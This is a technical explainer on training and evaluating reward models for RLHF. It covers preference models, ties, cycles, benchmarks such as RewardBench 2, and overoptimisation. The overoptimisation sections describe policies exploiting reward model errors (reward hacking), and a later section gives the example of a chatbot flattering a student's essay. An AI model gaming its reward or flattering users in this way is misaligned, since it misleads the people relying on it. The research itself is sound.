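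In a reward model, the added constant can be different for every prompt, because raters normally compare only responses to the same prompt. A poem with a score of 3 is not necessarily better than a tax explanation with a score of 1. No rater has compared the two, so the difference between their scores comes from how the network generalises. The constant doesn't affect the best policy under the KL penalty, because it multiplies the weight of every response to a given prompt by the same factor. But it can mislead a developer who keeps every response that scores above, say, 2, regardless of the prompt.

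Comparing responses to different prompts would put their scores on a common scale. Sun and colleagues argue that it would also make labels more accurate, because responses to different prompts usually differ more in quality than responses to the same prompt, and raters judge large differences more reliably. In their model, raters label 67.5% of pairs correctly at one level of variation in quality, and 77.8% when the variance is four times as large. However, their analysis shows that large gaps are harder to estimate. Raising the probability that one response is preferred from 50% to 51% increases the implied score gap by 0.04, while raising it from 98% to 99% increases the gap by 0.70. It is also unclear what a rater would mean by preferring a poem written for one prompt to a tax explanation written for another.

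The score gap depends on the raters as well as the responses. If careless raters choose A over B 65% of the time instead of 80%, the gap falls from 1.39 to 0.62, although neither response has changed. A small gap can therefore come from similar responses or from inconsistent judgement.

### Hard and soft labels

When the label is a probability $t$ instead of a plain win, the loss for a pair with score gap $d$ becomes

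$$-t \log \sigma(d) - (1-t)\log \sigma(-d)$$

The loss is smallest when the predicted probability equals the label $t$, which happens when the score gap is $\ln\frac{t}{1-t}$. Six votes for A and four for B have the same effect as ten copies of a soft label of 0.6.

The table shows these gaps and their effect on the best policy under the KL penalty, assuming the two responses were equally likely at the start.

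| Label | Score gap | How many times likelier the preferred response becomes, $\beta = 1$ | The same, $\beta = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.41 | 1.5 | 58 |
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 9 | 3.5 billion |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 99 | 9 × 10¹⁹ |

Confident labels therefore need to be especially well calibrated. Replacing 0.9 with 0.99 more than doubles the gap.

A hard label has $t = 1$, which no finite score gap can produce. Bradley treated the equivalent case, items that beat all the others, as a special problem that seldom arises in applications. In reward modelling it is normal, because a response that appears once and wins has won every comparison it was in. The scores stay finite because the same weights must fit many other pairs and developers stop training before the gaps grow too large.

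DPO has the same difficulty because it fits the policy's implied scores with the same loss. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) describes an alternative, identity preference optimisation (IPO), which uses the squared loss $(d-1)^2$ on the gap $d$. For each comparison, the loss is lowest at a gap of 1 and rises if the gap widens further. If raters split 60 to 40 on a pair, the average loss is lowest at a gap of 0.2, and at 99 to 1 it is lowest at 0.98. Near-certain preferences can therefore no longer dominate, but the gap is no longer the logarithm of the odds.

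### When other options matter

Luce's axiom fails most clearly when two options are nearly identical. Suppose a reader is equally likely to choose a poem or a plain explanation, and we add a copy of the poem with one word changed. If all three have equal worth, Luce's rule lowers the explanation's chance of being chosen from 50% to 33%. A real reader would probably still choose the explanation about half the time and split the rest between the two poems. The economist Gérard Debreu anticipated this kind of failure in 1960, and Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer (2014) note that researchers have since documented systematic violations of Luce's model.

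This is less of a problem when a rater sees only two responses. It returns if developers fit whole rankings with the Plackett–Luce model, which treats a ranking as a series of choices: the best of all the responses, then the best of those left, and so on. In the original worked example, before anyone compared A with C, the worths of A, B and C are 9.33, 2.33 and 1. The probability of ranking them in that order is

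$$\frac{9.33}{9.33 + 2.33 + 1} \times \frac{2.33}{2.33 + 1} \approx 0.52$$

A near-copy of B would make A less likely to come first, just as the copied poem did to the explanation.

Even when only two responses are compared, each can affect how the other is judged. Thurstone noted that an unusually good handwriting sample may make the one beside it look worse, which exaggerates the difference between them. He expected this effect to be slight for complicated specimens such as handwriting and larger for simple sensations such as weight.

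### When some responses are harder to judge

The Bradley–Terry model assumes that the errors are equally large for every pair. Thurstone (1927), in *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, showed that when they aren't, two equally good specimens can beat a third at different rates. Suppose B and C are equally good on average and both are better than A, but people disagree much more about C. B might beat A 90–95% of the time, while C beats A only 70–80% of the time, even though B and C would each win half the time when compared directly.

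If B beats A 92% of the time and C beats A 75% of the time, the Bradley–Terry model scores B 2.44 points above A and C only 1.10 points above A. It then predicts that B will beat C 79% of the time, when the true figure is 50%. In a chatbot's training data, B could be a short, familiar explanation and C an equally good but unusual one. The reward model would give C a lower score because C is harder to judge, and the policy would learn to avoid answers like it. If both were worse than A, the same uncertainty would raise C's score, because judging errors would let C beat A more often.

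Thurstone thought the assumption of equal errors was safe for lifted weights, which experimenters could make identical in appearance and temperature, but doubtful for English compositions. Chatbot responses are much more like compositions than weights, so the assumption may be doubtful for them too. Thurstone's later paper, *Stimulus Dispersions in the Method of Constant Stimuli*, describes a criterion for deciding whether a set of data justifies the assumption.

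An ordinal model can represent such differences by giving each response a probability for every possible rating. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) calculates the chance that A beats B as

$$P(A \succ B) = \sum_{s} p_A(s) \sum_{t < s} p_B(t)$$

where $p_A(s)$ is the probability that A deserves rating $s$. Suppose A always gets a 5, B always gets a 6, and C gets a 3 or a 9 with equal probability. B always beats A, while C beats A half the time, yet B and C are evenly matched. Three Bradley–Terry scores can't express this. The method can also train on labels of "good", "normal" or "bad", which give the ratings an absolute meaning that comparisons alone can't supply.

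The evidence that this predicts preferences better is mixed. On three benchmarks, the method's 32-billion-parameter model averaged 68.5%, compared with 64.3% for a 27-billion-parameter Bradley–Terry model from DeepSeek. But the whole advantage came from one benchmark, RMB. On PPE-P, which tests human preferences, the Bradley–Terry model led 68.3% to 63.9%. The two systems also started from different language models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the ordinal scores.

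### Ties

Thurstone's law and the original Bradley–Terry model both require every comparison to have a winner. Suppose that of 100 raters comparing two responses, 10 prefer A, 5 prefer B and 85 call it a tie. If the developer discards the ties, A wins two-thirds of the remaining judgements, which implies a score gap of 0.69. If each tie instead counts as half a win for each response, A wins 52.5% and the gap is only 0.10. Discarding ties, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, can make nearly equal responses look clearly different.

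Bradley describes two models that include ties. In the one by Rao and Kupper, a rater declares a tie when the perceived gap is below some threshold. Davidson's makes a tie most likely when the two responses have equal worth:

$$P(\text{tie}) = \frac{\nu\sqrt{\pi_A \pi_B}}{\pi_A + \pi_B + \nu\sqrt{\pi_A \pi_B}}$$

The number $\nu$ sets how common ties are across the whole dataset, so a pair with unusually many ties gets closer scores. For example, if equally good responses normally tie 20% of the time, $\nu$ is 0.5, and the pair above gets a gap of about 0.13. Bradley found that the two models give very similar results and regarded the choice between them as a matter of taste.

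Developers seldom need such a model if they force raters to choose, because near-random choices already produce a small score gap. Problems can arise when developers let raters declare a tie and then ignore it. Lambert says in his lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* that almost everyone reduces graded judgements to "chosen" and "rejected" for the Bradley–Terry loss. This also discards the difference between "slightly better" and "much better", which a soft label could preserve.

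### Cycles and general preference models

A single score for each response can't represent a cycle, in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A. Even a perfectly consistent rater can produce a cycle. Suppose a rater picks whichever response is better on at least two of three qualities, and the responses rank as follows.

| Quality | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
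| Accuracy | A | B | C |
| Brevity | B | C | A |
| Warmth | C | A | B |

Preferences among three responses can form a cycle. Response A might beat B on accuracy and warmth, B might beat C on accuracy and brevity, and C might beat A on brevity and warmth. If each wins 70% of the time, the best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three the same score and predicts 50% for every pair, so the reward model captures none of these quite strong preferences.

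Raheja and Pochhi give a similar explanation, that different attributes decide different comparisons, but they do not estimate how often people's preferences form cycles. Lambert says only that cycles can form when the choices are complex, so it is hard to say how much they matter in practice. The 80%, 70% and 60% results in the worked example violate the Bradley–Terry model without forming a cycle, because A still beats both of the others.

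A general preference model avoids the restriction by reading both responses together and predicting which one will win, without scoring either separately. It can learn any pattern of wins, but it gives the policy no score to maximise. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (Koriyama and Liang, 2026) describes one way to train a policy without such a score, Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and colleagues introduced. It treats training as a game between two policies, won by the one whose response people would prefer. Without a KL penalty, the solution is a policy that no other policy can beat more than half the time. For the cycle above, this policy writes A, B and C equally often. In the worked example, it always writes A, as would a policy trained to maximise the fitted scores.

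Koriyama and Liang object that Nash learning is pessimistic because it prepares the policy for the worst possible opponent. In their method, the policy starts from one response and moves to another, favouring those that people prefer to the current one, and repeats this until the probability of each response settles. They prove that when preferences are close to fitting a single score per response, their method and Nash learning nearly agree, and both stay close to ordinary RLHF. The first step matches RLHF with a reward equal to a response's average advantage over the starting policy's responses, and the second captures most of the effect of cyclic preferences. If cycles are weak, a general preference model adds little benefit for the extra work of judging responses in pairs.

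### Whether the right order is enough

Sun and colleagues answer many of these objections by arguing that a reward model may not need accurate probabilities. If a developer draws several responses and keeps the one with the highest score, only the order of the scores matters. Scores of 1, 2 and 3 lead to the same choice as scores of 1, 2 and 100. The raters' errors then don't need to follow a logistic curve, as long as raters choose correctly more often when the true difference in quality between two responses is larger.

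This allows a simpler method, similar to Han and colleagues' training on single responses. A classifier predicts whether a response won its comparison, and the log of the predicted odds is the score. But a mediocre response that beat a terrible one gets the same label as an excellent response that beat a good one. The Bradley–Terry loss takes the opponent into account.

However, RLHF with a KL penalty depends on the gaps between scores as well as their order, as the formula for the best policy, which Raheja and Pochhi also give, shows. Suppose three responses were equally likely at the start and $\beta = 1$. If their scores are 0, 1 and 2, the best policy writes the top response 67% of the time. If the scores are 0, 1 and 10, it does so 99.98% of the time, although the order is the same. Removing the penalty solves this only if the policy can reliably write the top response. Otherwise, the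 gaps still affect which policy is best. For example, compare a policy that always scores 1 with one that scores 0 or the top score with equal probability. Their average scores are equal if the top score is 2, but the second policy's average is five times as high if the top score is 10. A reward model that orders every pair correctly can therefore still train the policy to take the wrong risks.

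## Training and testing the reward model

The Bradley–Terry model needs a score for every response, including responses no rater has seen. Developers get these scores from a modified language model, which they train on the comparisons and test on comparisons held back from training.

### From language model to reward model

A language model computes a list of features, called the hidden state, for each token in a text. In the usual reward model design, which Lambert describes in *Reward Modeling*, developers replace the language model's output layer with one that turns the hidden state into a single score.

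Researchers read the reward model's score at the last token, usually an end-of-text marker. Each hidden state depends only on its own token and the ones before it, so only the last one reflects the whole prompt and response.

The new layer has a few thousand weights, while the rest of the network has billions, so a reward model's abilities come largely from the underlying language model. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models from several language models. Those built on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5, which is strong at maths, judged maths answers better than those built on Llama models ten times as large. Changing the preference data had no such clear effect on maths.

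Two related kinds of reward model are trained on correctness labels instead of preferences. An outcome reward model predicts at every token whether the final answer will be right, and a process reward model scores each step of the reasoning.

### One training step

Suppose a rater chose a response that the reward model scores at 3 over one that it scores at 4. The gap is 1.0 the wrong way round, so the model gives the rater's choice a probability of only 27%. Training raises the chosen score and lowers the rejected one, with a force equal to the probability that the model gave to the wrong outcome:

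$$1 - \sigma(r_w - r_l) = 1 - 0.27 = 0.73$$

Here $r_w$ is the chosen response's score and $r_l$ is the rejected one's. If the chosen response had scored 1.39 higher than the rejected one, the model would have given it an 80% probability of being preferred, and the force would have been 0.20.

Suppose a reward model has only two features, each with a weight of 1. The chosen response has feature values of 2 and 1, and the rejected one has 1 and 3. The differences, chosen minus rejected, are +1 and −2. With a step size of 0.1, training adds 0.1 × 0.73 × 1 ≈ 0.07 to the first weight and subtracts 0.1 × 0.73 × 2 ≈ 0.15 from the second. The chosen response's score stays at 3.00 and the rejected one's falls from 4.00 to 3.63, so the gap shrinks from 1.00 to 0.63. A real step averages over many pairs and also adjusts the layers below, which changes the features.

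The pairs on which the model disagrees most with the rater therefore have the most influence. This is useful if the rater was right. But if the model correctly scores a response 3 points higher and the rater clicked the other one by mistake, the force is 0.95, greater than for most correct labels. A network trained repeatedly on the same mistake can memorise it.

### InstructGPT's choices

Ouyang and colleagues built their reward model from a fine-tuned GPT-3 with 6 billion parameters, and used that size even for the 175-billion-parameter policy. This saved a lot of computing. Training a 175-billion-parameter reward model could also be unstable, which made such a model a poor starting point for the value function, a network that PPO uses to predict how much reward a response will receive.

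The loss for a prompt with $K$ ranked responses is the average over all its pairs:

$$L = -\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}} \sum_{\text{pairs}} \log \sigma(r_w - r_l)$$

Shuffling the pairs had caused overfitting because each response in a ranking of nine appears in eight pairs, so the network could train on it in eight separate updates during one pass over the data. The network already overfitted when it trained on the data more than once, and these repeats within a single pass had the same effect. Putting all 36 pairs into one update avoided them. It also took less compute, because the network processed each response once and used its score in all eight comparisons. Dividing the loss by the number of pairs stops a prompt with nine responses from counting six times as much as a prompt with four.

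Before reinforcement learning, the researchers added a constant to the scores so that the contractors' demonstrations averaged zero, which gave the scale a rough reference point.

A single pass over the data is still the most common practice, according to Lambert, though it isn't a firm rule. Of the 18 best reward models that Malik and colleagues trained with different combinations of base model and data, eight used two passes.

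The mix of training data also matters. Bai and colleagues found that a reward model trained mainly on helpfulness did much worse than chance at predicting choices about harm, and the reverse was true. This makes sense because the most helpful answer to a request for a bank robbery plan is also the most harmful. Reward models trained on both kinds of data learned both, and larger ones depended less on the exact proportions.

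### Changing the loss or the data

The plain loss treats a slight preference and a strong one alike. For Llama 2, Meta subtracted a margin $m$ from the score gap, which was larger when raters had called the chosen response significantly better:

$$L = -\log \sigma(r_w - r_l - m)$$

If the preferred response already scores 1.39 higher than the other, a margin of 1 raises the size of the gradient on the score gap from 0.20 to 0.40, so training pushes the scores apart more strongly. Meta reported that the margin improved accuracy on clearly different pairs, but dropped it for Llama 3 because the benefit shrank as the dataset grew. With a margin, the score gap also no longer equals the log odds of the rater's choice.

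Another approach combines comparisons with regression, in which the network learns to predict a rater's mark for a single response. NVIDIA trained its Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B reward model first on helpfulness marks and then on comparisons, giving more weight to stronger preferences. Marks give the scores an absolute reference that comparisons lack, but raters' marks are inconsistent.

Such changes to the loss probably don't help much. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, compared several reward models derived from the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2, and the original did better on average than every variant with a modified loss. They note that this may not hold for other model families.

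The researchers kept the plain Bradley–Terry loss and improved the data instead. They gathered 40 million pairs from public sources and kept 26 million. In each of eight rounds, people checked some of the labels, using search engines and AI tools where needed, and language models labelled other pairs after reading similar ones that people had labelled. The researchers trained a reward model on the AI labels and tested it on the human ones. They retrieved eight similar pairs for each pair it got wrong, and $8(1-p)$, rounded up, for each pair it predicted correctly with probability $p$. A probability of 0.7 therefore led to three more pairs. After the eight rounds, they extended the process to the rest of the pool automatically, using reward models to decide which labels to trust.

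The resulting 8-billion-parameter model, based on Qwen3, averaged 79.3 on seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8 for the best earlier open model in the comparison, which had 70 billion parameters. Figures in *Patterning in Practice* (2026) show a larger gain on RM-Bench, which tests whether style misleads a reward model. An older Skywork model based on Llama 3.1 8B scored 64.7, its successor of the same size scored 92.8, and a version trained with the 40-million-pair set scored 96.0. On the hardest pairs, the oldest of the three scored 49.3 and the newest 93.5. Better data made a large difference, though pairs collected from public sources may also resemble public tests, which could inflate the scores.

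### The ceiling on accuracy

The basic test of a reward model is held-out accuracy, which is the share of pairs left out of training where the model gives the higher score to the response a rater chose. Accuracy cannot reach 100%, because raters disagree and the model's scores for a pair can match only one of two opposite choices.

The rate at which raters agree with each other limits how accurate a reward model can be. Suppose two raters agree 73% of the time, as InstructGPT's contractors roughly did. If every pair is equally hard, a perfect predictor, which always picks the more popular response, is right about 84% of the time. If raters are instead unanimous on 46% of pairs and choose at random on the other 54%, they still agree 73% of the time (0.46 + 0.54 × 0.5 = 0.73). The perfect predictor is then right 73% of the time, on all the unanimous pairs and half of the others. Any other mixture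 of easy and hard pairs with the same agreement rate gives a ceiling between these two figures, as long as the predictor doesn't know which rater is judging.

To test InstructGPT's reward models, Ouyang and colleagues split the contractors into five groups. They trained a model on the choices of four groups, tested it on the fifth, and repeated this for each group. Accuracy was 72.4% on contractors whose choices were in the training data and 69.6% on the others. The small drop suggests that the models learned mostly preferences the contractors shared.

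The reward model matched a given label about as often as a second contractor would have. It is impossible to tell from these figures whether the model could have done much better. It had almost reached the highest achievable accuracy if the contractors disagreed mostly on pairs where they were equally likely to choose either option, but it was more than ten percentage points short if all pairs were about equally hard.

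Collecting more judgements per pair would help to distinguish the two cases. If 84% of raters prefer one response in every pair, the majority of three raters picks it 93% of the time, so the ceiling rises when developers test against majority votes. If the disagreements come from pairs where each rater's choice is a coin flip, extra votes don't raise the ceiling. OpenAI's training data could not show which case applied, because most pairs had only one judgement.

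### Calibration

Accuracy depends only on which response has the higher score, but the size of the gap between scores also affects training. A reward model is well calibrated if raters choose the higher-scoring response as often as the gap predicts.

Bai and colleagues found that reward models trained only on helpfulness did very well on this test. Those trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness were slightly underconfident, meaning they were right more often than their score gaps implied.

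These results apply to ordinary pairs. When the researchers looked only at pairs in which both responses scored highly, accuracy fell as they raised the minimum score. They suggest this is because good responses are harder to tell apart, are rare in the training data, and have scores that are closer together. Reinforcement learning trains the policy to produce responses in this high-scoring range. When workers compared versions of a policy from different points in training, the win rates didn't match the reward model's predictions.

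The reward model could also be confidently wrong. It scored 86% on a set of pairs about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, for which another group had reported a human average of 75%. Its three most confident mistakes were all failures of honesty. In the worst, on how American presidential elections work, it scored a fluent answer with false details much higher than one that admitted ignorance and suggested a web search. People had written both answers, and the reward model had trained only on text from AI models, which may explain the mistake. But the same error could also give high scores to a policy that learns to write fluent falsehoods.

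### RewardBench 2 and current scores

Developers compare reward models on public benchmarks. The first widely used one, RewardBench, was released in 2024 and tests whether a model can pick the better of two responses. Leading models soon passed 90% on it, but Liu and colleagues found that a rise from about 80% to over 90% didn't reliably bring better scores on other benchmarks. Of the top 20 models on RewardBench, 16 used the same base model, directly or indirectly, or very similar training data.

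RewardBench 2 is harder because the reward model usually has to pick the one good response out of four, so guessing gives 25% instead of 50%. It has 1,865 prompts, and about 70% of them come from real conversations with chatbots and had not been published before. Malik and colleagues divided them into six areas:

- Factuality: spotting errors, including subtle ones that a model was told to introduce.
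- Precise instructions: checking requirements such as answering without the letter "u".
- Maths: recognising a correct solution to problems from school to university level.
- Safety: judging when a response should comply and when it should refuse.
- Focus: telling an answer to the question from an answer to a slightly different one.
- Ties: treating equally correct answers alike.

The ties test checks whether a reward model strongly prefers some correct answers over others that are equally correct, which ordinary accuracy can't detect. For "Name a color of the rainbow", the model should score every correct colour above every wrong answer, and the gaps among correct colours should be smaller than the gap between correct and wrong answers. If the model scores green well above the other correct colours, training may teach the policy to always answer "green".

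Most models scored at least 20 points lower than on the original RewardBench. Skywork's 8-billion-parameter Llama model had the highest overall score, 84.1%. It scored 98.4% on focus but only 66.3% on following precise instructions.

That was still close to the best score a year later. In June 2026, *Skill-RM* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gave a language model a written procedure for judging, along with checklists and tools it could open when needed.

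| System | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o asked to judge | 64.9 | 73.1 | 59.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B asked to judge | 81.1 | 89.8 | 80.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B | 84.1 | 92.8 | 80.0 |
| Skill-RM with Qwen3.5-27B | 85.0 | 91.5 | 82.1 |
| The same, with extra material for each task | 86.0 | 91.5 | 89.7 |

The procedure seems to matter more than the extra information. When Chen and colleagues pasted the general resources directly into the judge's prompt, its average score on the three benchmarks fell from 83.9 to 81.0, while using the same resources through the procedure raised it to 86.2.

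A small classic reward model can evidently still compete with much larger judges on these tests, but its performance depends heavily on the task. On IF-RewardBench, where models rank responses by how well they follow detailed instructions, the same Skywork model's rankings correlated at only 0.13 with the correct ones, compared with 0.52 for Skill-RM.

These benchmarks mostly measure whether a reward model recognises correct answers, not whether it predicts what people like. Skywork's Qwen3-based 8-billion-parameter model scored 93.7% on the original RewardBench but only 70.6% on PPE Preference, which uses real human choices. Disagreement between people limits how high a model can score on PPE Preference, so 70.6% may be closer to the best possible score than it looks.

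### Whether a better score gives a better policy

A benchmark is useful to a developer only if it predicts what happens when a policy relies on the reward model. Whether it does depends on how the developer uses the scores.

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the policy writes $n$ responses and the reward model picks one. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models choose among 16 responses to questions from seven tests. The correlation between a reward model's score on RewardBench 2 and the quality of its selections was 0.87. This correlation is strong, but six of the seven tests had checkable answers, so the result is stronger evidence about picking correct responses than about picking ones people would like.

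The benchmark was much less useful for reinforcement learning. The researchers trained the same starting policy with PPO 17 times, each time using a different reward model. The policy averaged 54.1 on nine tests before training, and a version trained with DPO on the same preference data averaged 60.3. PPO raised the average to about the DPO score with every reasonably good reward model, whether that model had scored 50% or 68% on RewardBench 2.

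Some of the highest-scoring reward models did much worse. The policy's results dropped sharply when the policy and the reward model came from different lines of fine-tuned models or had different training prompts. The researchers advise developers to copy the recipe of a leading reward model instead of downloading the model. This advice is sensible, and it also means that developers can't use a public leaderboard to decide which reward model to use for reinforcement learning.

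Other studies also found weak links between benchmark scores and policy quality. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reported that, among the best models at the time, higher scores on the original RewardBench were associated with worse policies. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tested benchmarks of how well reward models adapt to individual users. Its own benchmark had a rank correlation of 0.37 with the results of PPO training, compared with 0.03 and 0.14 for two earlier benchmarks. All three values are multiples of 1/35, as they would be if only six reward models were ranked, and with six models even 0.37 could easily be due to chance.

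Accuracy can miss things that matter in training. Razin and colleagues, cited by Malik and colleagues, found that a good reward model also has to spread out its scores for the policy's own responses. If it ranks them correctly but gives them almost identical scores, the policy has little to learn from. A generative reward model can also reach the right verdict for bad reasons. *R-Align* (2026) found that verdict accuracy only weakly predicted how well the trained policy performed. A measure that also considered the reasoning predicted it far better, with a correlation of 0.95 on HelpSteer3 data.

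### Overoptimisation

Even an accurate reward model becomes misleading if a policy is trained hard enough to maximise its scores. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Measuring the effect with people would take a huge number of judgements, so *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a reward model in place of people.

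Researchers used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the "gold" standard and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those pairs. When they optimised a policy for a proxy's score, that score kept rising, but the gold score rose at first, levelled off and then fell.

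The researchers measured how far the policy had moved by $d$, the square root of the KL divergence from its starting point. For best-of-$n$ sampling, the gold score followed

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

and for reinforcement learning,

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ describes the early gains and $\beta$ describes how quickly they disappear. Suppose $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.2. With best-of-$n$ sampling, the gold score peaks at 1.25 when $d$ is 2.5, which corresponds to picking the best of about 1,400 responses. Picking the best of 60,000 lowers the score to 1.16. The researchers chose their best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it predicted the results well up to $n = 60{,}000$.

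Larger proxies did better. In reinforcement learning, increasing their size hardly affected $\alpha$ but reduced $\beta$, and a small reduction in $\beta$ can make the peak come much later. With $\alpha = 1$, lowering $\beta$ from 0.5 to 0.4 raises the KL divergence at the peak from 7 to 20, and the best gold score from 1.4 to 1.8. The policy's size made much less difference. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than a 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started out better, but the two peaked at almost the same distance.

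Gao and colleagues offer two explanations for the gap between the proxy and gold scores. The first is noise in the proxy's scores. If the true differences between responses and the proxy's errors have equal variance, a response that scores 2 points above average is on average only 1 point better, because high-scoring responses tend to have errors that raised their scores. This makes the gains smaller than expected, but with normally distributed errors it would not make the gold score fall. They attribute the fall mainly to the second cause, which is responses unlike any in the proxy's training data. For example, longer answers may be better throughout that data, so the proxy keeps giving higher scores to longer answers even after the extra words stop being useful.

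The gold model is only a stand-in for people. It has the same architecture as the proxies, and the experiment leaves out any difference between raters' labels and what they want.

Bai and colleagues tested for overoptimisation with human data. They split their comparisons in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They trained a policy to maximise the score from one reward model and used the other to check the results. The two scores agreed until the policy had trained on about 150,000 samples. After that, the reward model used for training gave higher scores than the other, so the policy had begun to exploit errors specific to that model's half of the data. Larger reward models were more robust than smaller ones. The test can't detect errors that both reward models share, and they probably share many, since the same workers and instructions produced both halves. Overoptimisation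 had therefore started by about 150,000 samples, but it may have begun earlier.

Methods that skip the reward model can also overoptimize. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods such as DPO, using GPT-4's judgements to measure quality. Win rates followed the same formula as in reinforcement learning. Correcting for response length did not solve the problem and may have made it worse.

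### How much more data helps

Gao and colleagues found that proxy reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Beyond that, more data helped, as long as it was new. Four passes over the same comparisons left the gold score unchanged, while one pass over four times as many improved it substantially. They could not find a clear formula for the effect of adding data.

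Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. With $M$ comparisons and a limit of $K$ on the KL divergence, they find that the achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M, K)}$$

If the quality of responses follows a normal distribution, the best of $N$ random responses is at most about $\sqrt{2 \log N}$ standard deviations above average. A dataset of $M$ comparisons contains at most $2M$ different responses and gives no information about the rest, so the expected gain from even a perfect method is at most about $\sqrt{2\log(2M)}$ standard deviations. This limit is 3.8 standard deviations with 600 comparisons and 5.2 with 300,000, so 500 times as much data raises it by only a little more than a third.

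The researchers tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, the formula explained 99.2% of the variation in the best gold score, compared with 57% for a straight line. Plain $\log M$ explained almost as much, at 99.0%, and slightly outperformed the formula when the labels were noisy. The evidence for slow growth is therefore much stronger than the evidence for the square root.

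The formula also suggests that the useful limit on how far the policy moves, measured by KL divergence, grows with $\log M$, so doubling the data justifies raising the limit by only about 0.7. But Aouad and colleagues tested the formula only with best-of-$n$ sampling and a reweighting of existing responses that imitates reinforcement learning. They have not yet tested it on human preferences or by training a policy.

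### Remedies for overoptimisation

The KL penalty is the standard protection, but it may be less useful than its popularity suggests. When Gao and colleagues varied it, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, not on the penalty. A stronger penalty had much the same effect as stopping the training earlier. They warn that this result could be sensitive to the training settings. Bai and colleagues used a penalty of only 0.001 times the KL divergence. Since the divergence was typically below 100, the penalty took less than 0.1 off the reward, and they thought it might be unnecessary. If the penalty mainly slows the policy's movement, developers still have to find the right stopping point, and they can't find it from the reward model's own score.

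An ensemble combines several reward models and treats disagreement between their scores as a sign that a response's reward is unreliable. Suppose three reward models give one response scores of 2.0, 1.9 and −0.5, and another 1.2, 1.1 and 1.0. The first response has a slightly higher average, but a cautious developer who compares the lowest scores will choose the second. This works if the models make different mistakes. If all three learned from the same data that longer is better, they will all give a long, empty answer a high score. Aouad and colleagues cite two studies in which ensembles reduced overoptimisation. Eisenstein and colleagues, who wrote one of them, state in their title that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

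Fresh comparisons deal more directly with the cause, and Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit. If a developer covers the same total distance $d$ in $k$ equal stages, with a new reward model for each, the final gold score rises by

$$\beta d \log k$$

With $\beta = 0.2$ and $d = 5$, four stages add 1.4 to the score, and using eight stages instead of four adds another 0.7. This assumes that each new reward model is as good as the last and that the distances add up. Neither is certain, since reward models tend to be less accurate on better responses. Still, Bai and colleagues' controlled test of fresh comparisons supports the general idea.

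## When a rater's choice is not what the rater wants

New comparisons and larger reward models make scores match raters' choices more closely, but they can't correct mistakes in those choices. If raters prefer a confident false answer to a cautious true one, a reward model that predicts their choices perfectly will score the false answer higher.

### Choices, preferences, interests and values

Suppose a student asks a chatbot whether an essay is ready to hand in. One response praises the essay, and the other points out that its second half contradicts the first. The student chooses the praise. After rereading the essay, they might have chosen the criticism, and that would be their considered preference. A better essay is in the student's interest, whichever response they enjoy reading. The student may also value honesty and believe that tutors shouldn't flatter people.

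Gabriel's *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) distinguishes several possible targets for an AI system. Revealed preferences are what we infer from people's behavior. Informed preferences are what people would want if they were rational and knew the facts. Interests are what is good for them, and values are beliefs about what is good or bad and what ought to be promoted. Gabriel gives three reasons not to rely on revealed preferences. People want things that harm them, for example because of ignorance or addiction. They also have preferences about how others should live, and some of these are malicious. People who have had few opportunities may learn to want less than they deserve. Better information removes only some of these problems, since a well-informed person can still want to hurt somebody.

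In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out that "preference" can mean a tendency to choose something, a liking for it, or a judgement that it is better all things considered. They argue that people construct preferences from reasons and values. In their account, a person evaluates the options by separate standards, such as honesty and kindness, weighs the standards against each other, and then decides. Sometimes the weighing fails, and the person can't say that either option is better or that the two are equal. A rater who has to choose one anyway records a preference that they don't have.

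In many comparisons, the rater's choice, preference and interest coincide, as when one response answers the question and the other is gibberish. They are more likely to differ when both responses look good, which is the usual case once a policy has improved.

### Choices without a settled preference

Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people answer questions they have no opinion on. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for this behaviour in PRISM, a public dataset in which people score chatbot responses out of 100. Of the 683 pairs they found of nearly identical exchanges scored by the same person, 136 had scores at least 15 points apart. One rater gave the greeting "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

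The researchers then classified 44 inconsistent cases in which the prompt and response were identical both times. They judged that 25 involved content nobody could have a real preference about, such as the greeting. In another 14, the rater seemed to have formed a preference on the spot. For example, one person gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. The researchers had selected these cases for being inconsistent, so the 25 out of 44 can't be used to estimate how common empty judgements are in general. People also use a 100-point scale loosely, even when they are sure which of two responses they like better.

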